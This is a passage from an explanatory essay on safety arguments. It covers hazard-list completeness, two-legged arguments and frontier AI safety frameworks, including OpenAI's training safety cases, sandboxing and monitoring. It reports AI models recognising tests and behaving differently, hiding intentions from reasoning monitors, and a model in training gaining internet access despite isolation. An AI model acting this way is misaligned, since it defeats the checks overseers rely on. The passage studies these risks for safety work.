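In the case with obscure problems, each search finds 70% of the obvious problems and 5% of the obscure ones. The searches overlap a lot because both find most of the obvious problems. Together they find 26 different problems, and the estimated number remaining is 6, but the actual number is 74. The estimate is also too low when both teams have the same blind spot. If both take the prescription as given, neither will list prescribing mistakes, and the calculation will not include them.

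In the other case, which is closer to what the first premise predicts, each method finds 80% of the problems it suits and 20% of the rest, so the overlap is small and the estimate is too high. A small overlap can therefore mean either that many problems remain or that the methods are good at finding different problems. Engineers could get a better idea by having two people use each method separately, so they could compare two threat searches.

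Software engineers have used capture-recapture since the early 1990s, mostly for inspections in which several people look for defects in the same document. When researchers tested it on documents with a known number of defects, the estimates tended to be too low, and they were unreliable with only two readers. This is consistent with some defects being harder to find than others. But the readers were all doing the same kind of search, so these results are only a rough guide to how well capture-recapture would work with a threat search and a claims search.

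### Arguments with two legs

It seems natural to be more confident that a pump is safe when a threat list and a claim list both suggest it than when only one does. Bloomfield and Littlewood, in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, connect this idea with the saying that two heads are better than one. Safety engineers call an argument with two separate lines of support a two-legged argument.

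In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) used a simplified model to calculate how much a second leg adds. The claim in their model is that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. One leg is a long series of tests without a failure. The other is verification, meaning here a successful check of the system against its specification.

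The testing leg relies on an oracle, which is whatever the testers use to decide whether each result is correct, and a bad oracle may miss failures. The verification leg relies on the specification, which may be wrong. These doubts are often connected, because someone who misunderstands what a pump should do may make the same mistake in the specification and the oracle.

Littlewood and Wright represented an expert's initial beliefs as probabilities and calculated how the evidence should change them. The results depended on those initial beliefs.

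| Effect of combining the legs | Confidence from tests alone | Confidence from verification alone | Confidence from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second leg helps | 88% | 88% | 95.5% |
| Tests add almost nothing to verification | 70.76% | 67.02% | 67.03% |
| Verification lowers the confidence from tests | 99.96% | 96.59% | 96.71% |

Where the second leg helps, it reduces the doubt from 12% to 4.5%. Multiplying the two legs' doubts, as if the legs were independent in the simplest sense, would have given only 1.4%. In another example, the doubts about the oracle and the specification were strongly connected. Tests alone left a doubt of 7.4%, and adding verification reduced it only to 6.2%.

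Surprisingly, a successful check can lower confidence. In the example where this happens, the expert is almost sure that the specification is correct but thinks only about 1 system in 100 is perfect. If the specification is correct, an imperfect system almost never passes the check. If the specification is wrong, every system passes in the model. After the successful tests, a pass is therefore about 90 times as likely with a wrong specification as with a correct one. When the system passes, the expert's doubt about the specification rises from 0.04% to 3.7%. The expert also believes that systems built to a wrong specification tend to be less reliable, and now suspects that the oracle is wrong too, so the tests are now less reassuring.

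In a simpler example, a teacher gives a very hard exam to a student who has done well all year. If the student gets every answer right, the teacher may wonder whether somebody leaked the paper, because full marks are a good sign only if the exam was fair.

Littlewood and Wright do not claim that this happens often. They say that some of the beliefs in the example may be unrealistic, and that their assumption about a wrong specification is deliberately pessimistic. They never found a case in which adding successful tests to a successful verification lowered confidence. But their results do show that how much a second leg helps depends on which doubts the two legs share.

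If an engineer compares hundreds of threats with hundreds of claims for a pump and finds no gaps, both lists may be excellent, or someone may have written the claims by negating the threats. In the second case, the lists match by logic, so the comparison is no evidence that either is complete. A reviewer should ask how the team wrote the lists before treating a perfect match as a good sign.

### Making the searches more independent

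If one team writes both lists, it is likely to make the same mistakes in both. A team that has only seen the pump at bed height may leave gravity flow off the threat list and never write a claim about it. Writing both lists can still help one team somewhat, since a person who forgot a threat may remember it when asked what the design relies on. But it is unlikely to help with something that nobody on the team knows.

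The most obvious remedy is to have different people write the lists without seeing each other's work until they compare it. Separate teams can still miss the same things if they rely on the same documents, so they could start from different sources. For a pump, the team listing threats could use complaints, recalls and conversations with nurses, while the team listing claims uses the drawings, the software and the hospital's procedures. FDA already recommends using complaints and recall databases in the hazard analysis.

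The teams should also state their assumptions. If both wrote down "the prescription is correct" before starting, somebody could notice that neither list would include a prescribing mistake. The teams could then decide whether to extend the lists or leave the problem to the hospital's pharmacists.

FDA recommends that manufacturers write a separate argument that their hazard analysis is complete. Bandur and colleagues suggest supporting such an argument by having an independent team of experts look for more hazards after the first team has finished. If the experts find none, the list may be complete, or they may not have searched thoroughly. The manufacturer could test how thoroughly they search by removing ten known hazards from the copy of the list it gives them. If they find only three of the ten, their failure to find anything new is weak evidence that the list is complete.

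Complete independence between two lists is probably impossible. Two engineers who have never met may have studied the same textbooks and may trust the same supplier's data sheet. Littlewood and Wright point out that researchers have found independence extremely hard to achieve even between separately developed versions of a program. So it is safer to assume that two lists share some omissions, even when different people wrote them.

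### Paperwork

Time that engineers spend comparing lists is time they can't spend improving the pump. Large documents are also hard to review. Weinstock and Goodenough note that FDA's reviewers already receive a huge amount of evidence for the most critical software and have limited time to consider it. The people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case treated it as paperwork, and a second list would have given them more of it.

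This is a good reason to keep the comparison small. Engineers could begin with threats that could kill a patient and claims that support several safeguards, and record only the gaps, since a long list of matches doesn't help the person designing a valve. FDA says the argument should be in proportion to the pump's risk and complexity, and to how familiar people are with its risks and safeguards. A manufacturer that makes a cosmetic change, such as a new case colour, should not have to repeat the whole comparison.

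FDA also suggests tracing each identified hazard to at least one safeguard and checking that every safeguard works. This would reveal a hazard with no safeguard, such as gravity flow with no valve. But it would not necessarily reveal the problem with the error log, because the log is evidence about the pump, not a safeguard in it. If a manufacturer already does this tracing, looking for a threat to each claim adds fairly little work. The Common Criteria uses similar two-way tracing.

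The comparison helps only if somebody acts on it. If the engineers find that gravity flow has no matching claim and just add the claim "the drug never flows too fast", the table will look complete but the pump will be just as dangerous. They also have to test the flow and, if necessary, change the design.

### When one good method is enough

A second search is most useful when the first missed many problems. Suppose a pump has 50 problems, and a claims search would find half of those a threat search missed. If the threat search found 48 problems, the claims search would add one more on average. If the threat search found 20, the claims search would add an average of 15.

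But teams usually don't know which position they are in. The students who applied STRIDE to the newspaper system, for example, seemed unaware of how much they had missed. A second search on part of the system could give a team an early warning. If it turns up several serious problems in a week, the team should probably extend it to the whole system. If it turns up none, the team has some reason to stop, provided that the people who did the second search were competent and didn't copy the first list.

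Some methods already combine the two approaches. With STPA, for example, a team produces both a threat list and a claim list from the same diagram, so anything the team left out of the diagram is missing from both lists. If the diagram does not include the clerk who prints the wristbands, the team will probably leave the wrong barcode off both lists.

A manufacturer with time for only one more search could ask a new team to list threats again instead of listing claims. This may work just as well if most of the benefit comes from new people rather than a new method. For now, the choice depends on the system. Listing claims is probably the better use of the time if the existing lists contain many ways for a pump to fail but little about what the hospital has to do. Another threat search is probably better if the claims are detailed but nobody has asked nurses what goes wrong on a night shift.

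## Threat models and safety claims for frontier AI systems

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and operate other programs, and a new model may be able to do things that no earlier one could. Its developer therefore has few accident records to search and a wide range of possible harm to consider. An infusion pump, by comparison, does one job, and FDA has tens of thousands of reports of pumps going wrong. Most frontier AI developers began with threat models and have only recently started to write safety claims as well.

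### Threat models in safety frameworks

After an international summit on AI safety in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks from their models. Most companies track two to four categories of danger, such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and people losing control of a model.

For each category, a typical framework has four steps:

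1. The company describes how the harm could come about, which is its threat model.
2. It works out what a model would have to be able to do for this to happen, and sets a capability threshold at that level.
3. Testers check whether each new model reaches the threshold.
4. If a model does, the company adds safeguards or holds the model back until it can.

In Meta's framework, for example, one threat is an AI that breaks into a well-protected company network without human help. The ability to solve difficult hacking exercises as well as a professional could make this possible.

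A framework of this kind starts with threats but relies on the claims that a model below the threshold is safe without the extra safeguards and that a model above it is safe with them.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median score for identifying risks was 16%, and the highest was OpenAI's 32%.

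| What the evaluators looked for | What they found |
|---|---|
| Reasons for leaving out a category of danger | Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10% |
| A process for finding new categories of danger | Nine companies scored 0%, and none scored above 10% |
| Threat models that explain how harm could happen | Meta scored 41% and xAI 31%, and the rest scored between 4% and 29% |
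| A commitment to update threat models after adversarial tests | No company scored above 10% |
| Estimates of how likely and how severe each scenario is | No company published any |

Cohere said it left out nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves because research on the likelihood of these dangers is still immature. This comes close to an argument from ignorance, because a lack of good research on a danger is not evidence that the danger is small.

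The frameworks were weakest on new categories of danger. An early version of OpenAI's framework described its existing categories as "almost certainly not exhaustive" and included a workstream to find new ones. OpenAI later dropped the workstream. The company may still look for new dangers, but outsiders can no longer hold it to a promise to do so.

Outsiders also rarely check the threat models. Anthropic stood out for expecting independent validation, but only of its security threat models, not those for its main categories of danger. It also promised to make a compelling case that it had mapped the most likely and consequential threat models, which commits it to arguing for a completeness claim instead of assuming it.

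Stelling and colleagues also object to unsupported claims. No company tried to show in advance that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk at an acceptable level, and few had said clearly what level they would accept. No company set a convincing numerical standard for its safeguards either, such as a limit on how often users can trick a model into breaking its rules. Google DeepMind weakened its earlier framework's commitment to update its safety cases after adversarial tests and changes to its threat models. In the next version, the company said only that it may update them if it considers this necessary.

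The evaluators judged only the published frameworks, so a company could score badly despite having thorough private procedures, or score well while breaking its promises. They also scored whether a company describes a process, not how good the process is. The evaluators worked at SaferAI, which had helped write G42's framework, which came third. During the study, Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version, removing its promise to pause unilaterally but explaining the change at length.

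### Arguments that a model cannot cause the harm

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. When models were weaker, the simplest explanation was often what researchers call an inability argument, which is that the model could not do the dangerous thing even if somebody wanted it to.

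A medicine bottle maker argues the same way when it gives a bottle to a group of small children and none can open it. The argument holds only if the maker has thought of the ways children open bottles, including with their teeth, and the children in the test are about as strong and patient as children at home.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) uses the Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation to set out an inability argument for cyberattacks, which argues that a model lacks the capabilities to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. Developers already used threat models and tests, but they mostly left readers to work out how the two fitted together. The template makes the connection explicit, and each step in the argument depends on a claim that could be false.

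| Step | What the developer does | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Risk models | Lists the ways the model could contribute to a serious attack | No serious way is missing |
| Proxy tasks | Chooses test tasks that stand in for each risk model | A model able to contribute to the attack would pass the tasks |
| Test settings | Decides which tools, how much time and how many attempts the model gets | An attacker could not get much more out of the model |
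| Results | Runs the tests and finds that the model fails | The scoring is accurate, and the model was trying |

The risk models are a threat list, so no test covers a kind of misuse that nobody thought of. The remaining claims are that the tests represent the threats, and those claims can be false even when the list is complete.

Testers can miss a dangerous capability if they make too few attempts. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of independent attempts. Testers who let it try ten times would see no success about 90% of the time, and might conclude that it cannot do the task. An attacker who let it try 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The test therefore supports the claim only if the testers make about as many attempts as an attacker would.

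A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI now recommends that developers track how often this happens and stop if it exceeds limits they have set, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

Feakins and colleagues criticise one step in the 2024 template. The claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, without what Toulmin calls a warrant, an argument that explains why the evidence is enough. This warrant would also be unusually hard to write, because a tester cannot easily choose a task to represent an attack that nobody has invented.

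### When a model becomes capable

An inability argument no longer holds once a model gains the ability. OpenAI's main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, sets a Critical threshold for the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 the company determined that its upcoming Astra model might have reached that threshold. In September, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level.

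OpenAI can no longer argue that this model is too bad at cyberattacks to be dangerous, so it has to argue that its safeguards work. This requires claims about computer networks, monitoring software and the people who respond to alerts. These claims are harder to keep true than a claim about one model's abilities, because a newly discovered software flaw can suddenly make one of them false.

Safety claims also take a lot of time and computing to support. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it gets. According to Help Net Security, monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of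 a concern coming to light. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they should pause the activity.

In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's agents were not isolated as intended, so a claim that other safeguards depended on was false. Two employees had warned executives about security months earlier, and the executives ignored them, according to a New York Times report published in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. If the report is right, the employees had found a defeater, but nobody had to answer it before the tests went ahead.

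### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applied the company's risk assessments to released models and, for some risks, to models used internally. The assessments therefore did not cover most of training, when a model may already be running programs and using other tools.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, is an attempt to fill that gap. The company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI accepts that it will be hard to make a safety case for an AI model as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant, because models become complex in new ways as their capabilities grow.

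The technical guidelines amount to three claims:

- Training does not teach the model to misbehave. To support this, developers look for training tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and penalise attempts to cheat.
- The model cannot get out of its sandbox, the isolated environment where it runs. Developers test this by having versions of the model from the same training run attack the sandbox, after checking that the exercise is safe.
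- If the model does misbehave, somebody notices in time. A monitoring system alerts a person on call and can pause the run automatically.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. A developer would need a separate argument for releasing the model or for letting its own employees use it.

卜's article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how OpenAI wants people to check these claims. After one team writes a safety case, a colleague from outside the team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk. The team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any one of whom can stop the training run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is valid, and the company has a plan for pausing every affected run if someone discovers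 a problem that could undermine the case.

The dissenting report partly addresses Leveson's objection to safety cases, because someone other than the authors has to look for faults. The plan to pause applies when a claim stops being true, for example when someone finds a new vulnerability that invalidates a claim about the sandbox.

The claim that somebody will notice misbehaviour still depends on a threat list. According to 卜, the monitoring system has to catch known kinds of misbehaviour, so the claim covers only misbehaviour that somebody has listed or that resembles something on the list. The guidelines describe what a safety case should contain, so they are not evidence that any particular case is sound.

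### Layers of protection

By 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it had introduced safety cases and was requiring a safety review before a model could move from one stage to the next. It relies on different protections at each stage.

| Stage | Where the model works | What OpenAI relies on most |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In sandboxes, with no live internet access during training | Sandboxing and monitoring |
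| Internal deployment | With employees, on practical tasks | The model's alignment, controls on the system around it, and monitoring |
| External deployment | With the public and other organisations | The model's alignment and controls on the system around it |

Alignment means that the model acts as its developers intend. OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relies heavily on isolating the model. But the claim that the model is aligned becomes much more important when employees connect it to their messages and code. A safety case for research could therefore be sound and still provide little evidence that this later use is safe, much as the claim about Ariane 4's speed was true but did not apply to Ariane 5.

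At the level crossing, all three claims had to be true. With layered protections, any one layer should be enough to prevent harm, so harm requires every layer to fail:

P(harm) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A failed) × P(C fails, given that A and B failed).

Suppose each of three layers has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 1,000. But if one layer's failure raises each of the others' chance of failing to 50%, the chance that all three fail is 10% × 50% × 50%, or 2.5%. This is 25 times higher, even though each layer's overall chance of failing is still 10%.

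OpenAI's monitors read a model's reasoning as well as its actions. A model that left its real intentions out of that reasoning could look aligned in tests and also be harder for the monitors to catch. This is a particular reason to expect connected failures in AI models, as with the shared power cabinet at the crossing. OpenAI recognises the dependence on visible reasoning and measures how well monitors can detect unsafe behaviour, both during training and before release.

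Monitors' ability to follow a model's reasoning can also decline from one model to the next. Korbak, Wang and Balesni mention in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that Korbak worked on the cause of such a decline in Astra-class models. Evidence that monitors can follow an older model's reasoning may therefore not apply to its successor.

The claim about isolation failed again in September. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the Chinese technology site IT之家's summary of the November post, reports that a model in training gained limited internet access on 20 September despite its isolation. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has also built a control room that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

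OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet or contact agents they should not be able to contact. This search for threats is meant to support the claim that the sandbox contains the models inside it. It should find more than a one-off test would, since the attackers improve along with the models being contained. But if the attacking models miss the same flaws as the engineers who built the sandbox, a month without an escape is weaker evidence than it seems.

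### Do AI safety cases start too late?

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the safety-case tradition at York, think that most work on AI safety cases has borrowed the name without the method. They argue as follows:

1. People who propose safety cases for frontier AI justify them by pointing to their use in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.
2. In those industries, a safety case rests on systematic hazard analysis, and engineers maintain it from the start of development until they retire the system.
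3. Most proposed AI safety cases have little of either.
4. Experience in other industries is therefore a poor reason to expect them to work.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but the record of safety cases in other industries is less impressive than the first premise suggests. Habli, one of the three authors, had already conceded elsewhere that the evidence for safety cases is poor. AI developers might follow the traditional method faithfully and still not know how much it helps.

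Feakins and colleagues object to defining hazards by the size of the harm. An influential proposal by Clymer and colleagues considers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. If a developer trains a model towards a slightly wrong goal, Feakins and colleagues ask whether the goal becomes a hazard only once the damage reaches billions of dollars, and who decides. In a conventional hazard log, engineers would record the wrong goal from the start and then estimate how much harm it could cause.

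They give an example of how this could work for dangerous knowledge about weapons. The developer first acknowledges that it cannot remove all such knowledge from the training data. It then trains the model with human feedback to refuse dangerous requests, and adds further safeguards because this training is imperfect. Finally, a named person decides whether to accept the remaining risk, including the risk that training on human feedback makes the model more likely to flatter its users. The log therefore also records a hazard that a safeguard created.

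Feakins and colleagues compare AI models with aircraft engines. Engineers test engines by firing birds into them, but they consider an aircraft safe because of careful decisions throughout its design, not merely because the test aircraft did not crash. By contrast, many AI safety cases begin with a finished model, after the developer has chosen the training data and the design, and argue that tests found nothing wrong with it.

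Supporters of AI safety cases could reply that they concentrate on catastrophes deliberately, since a team with limited time may reasonably put preventing mass deaths ahead of reducing flattery. This justifies investigating the worst outcomes first, but not leaving out a smaller hazard that could grow into one of them.

Another reply is that the proposals are broader than Feakins and colleagues suggest. Buhl and colleagues wrote about whether systems are safe enough to develop as well as deploy, and they count design and training as development. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the paper discusses the whole life of a system, but only briefly. Some policies have also explicitly called for hazards to be identified. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes one that called for a case identifying the most relevant risks from models with misaligned goals and explaining how the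 company had reduced them. Stelling and colleagues found a similar commitment in Anthropic's framework, but no plan for carrying it out.

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines partly address the complaint about timing, because they require documentation before a reinforcement learning run continues. But a model has usually learned most of what it knows from text before that stage, so a safety case that starts with reinforcement learning comes too late to influence which text is chosen.

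Aircraft engineers can calculate a great deal about a wing from its design, but nobody can reliably predict an AI model's capabilities from its training data and code. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not transfer to AI. A safety case for an AI model will probably have to rely more on tests of the finished model than an aircraft's safety case relies on tests of the finished aircraft, even if the AI developer also starts the case earlier.

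The top goal in their example is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They support it with arguments about two hazardous events, weapons capabilities and a model that only pretends to be aligned, which they chose as illustrations. A real case would need to cover many more events and give some reason to believe that the list was complete.

### Do safety cases harm clear thinking?

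Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people worse at finding out what is true, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. This is close to Leveson's concern about confirmation bias.

Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. In their view, Greenblatt is really objecting to "paper safety", the practice of writing a document to confirm a decision already made. Safety engineers have criticised this practice for decades.

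That is a fair description of a good safety case, but it does not fully answer the objection. A company that has spent heavily on training a model has a strong reason to want the argument for releasing it to succeed, however early work on the safety case begins. Greenblatt's alternative also has a weakness. Someone eventually has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to release the model, and if nobody writes down the argument connecting the evidence to that decision, outsiders have nothing specific to challenge.

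A dissenting report is one way to get the argument without relying on its author's fairness, but OpenAI's dissenter works for the same company as the author. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues argue for close collaboration with outside experts and for freedom to disagree openly. OpenAI had dismissed all three the previous week, in disputed circumstances, and Wang had co-led its safety cases programme. They write that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter gives only one side's account, but whatever happened at OpenAI, an employee who fears losing a job over a dissenting report is likely to write a milder one.

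Stephen Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined how sure anyone can be of a safety case's conclusion. They applied Assurance 2.0 to an inability argument about cyber misuse and found it difficult to put numbers on their confidence, although trying to do so helped improve the argument. This agrees with Bloomfield and Rushby's own caution about such numbers.

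Barrett and colleagues also had language models estimate confidence in the lowest claims of the argument using the Delphi method. In this method, panel members give separate estimates, see one another's answers and then revise their own. Other people can rerun a panel of models to check the result, which is difficult with human experts. But language models often learn from much of the same text, so they may make the same mistakes. If ten models agree that a set of hacking exercises represents real attacks, that could be much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who have defended different networks.
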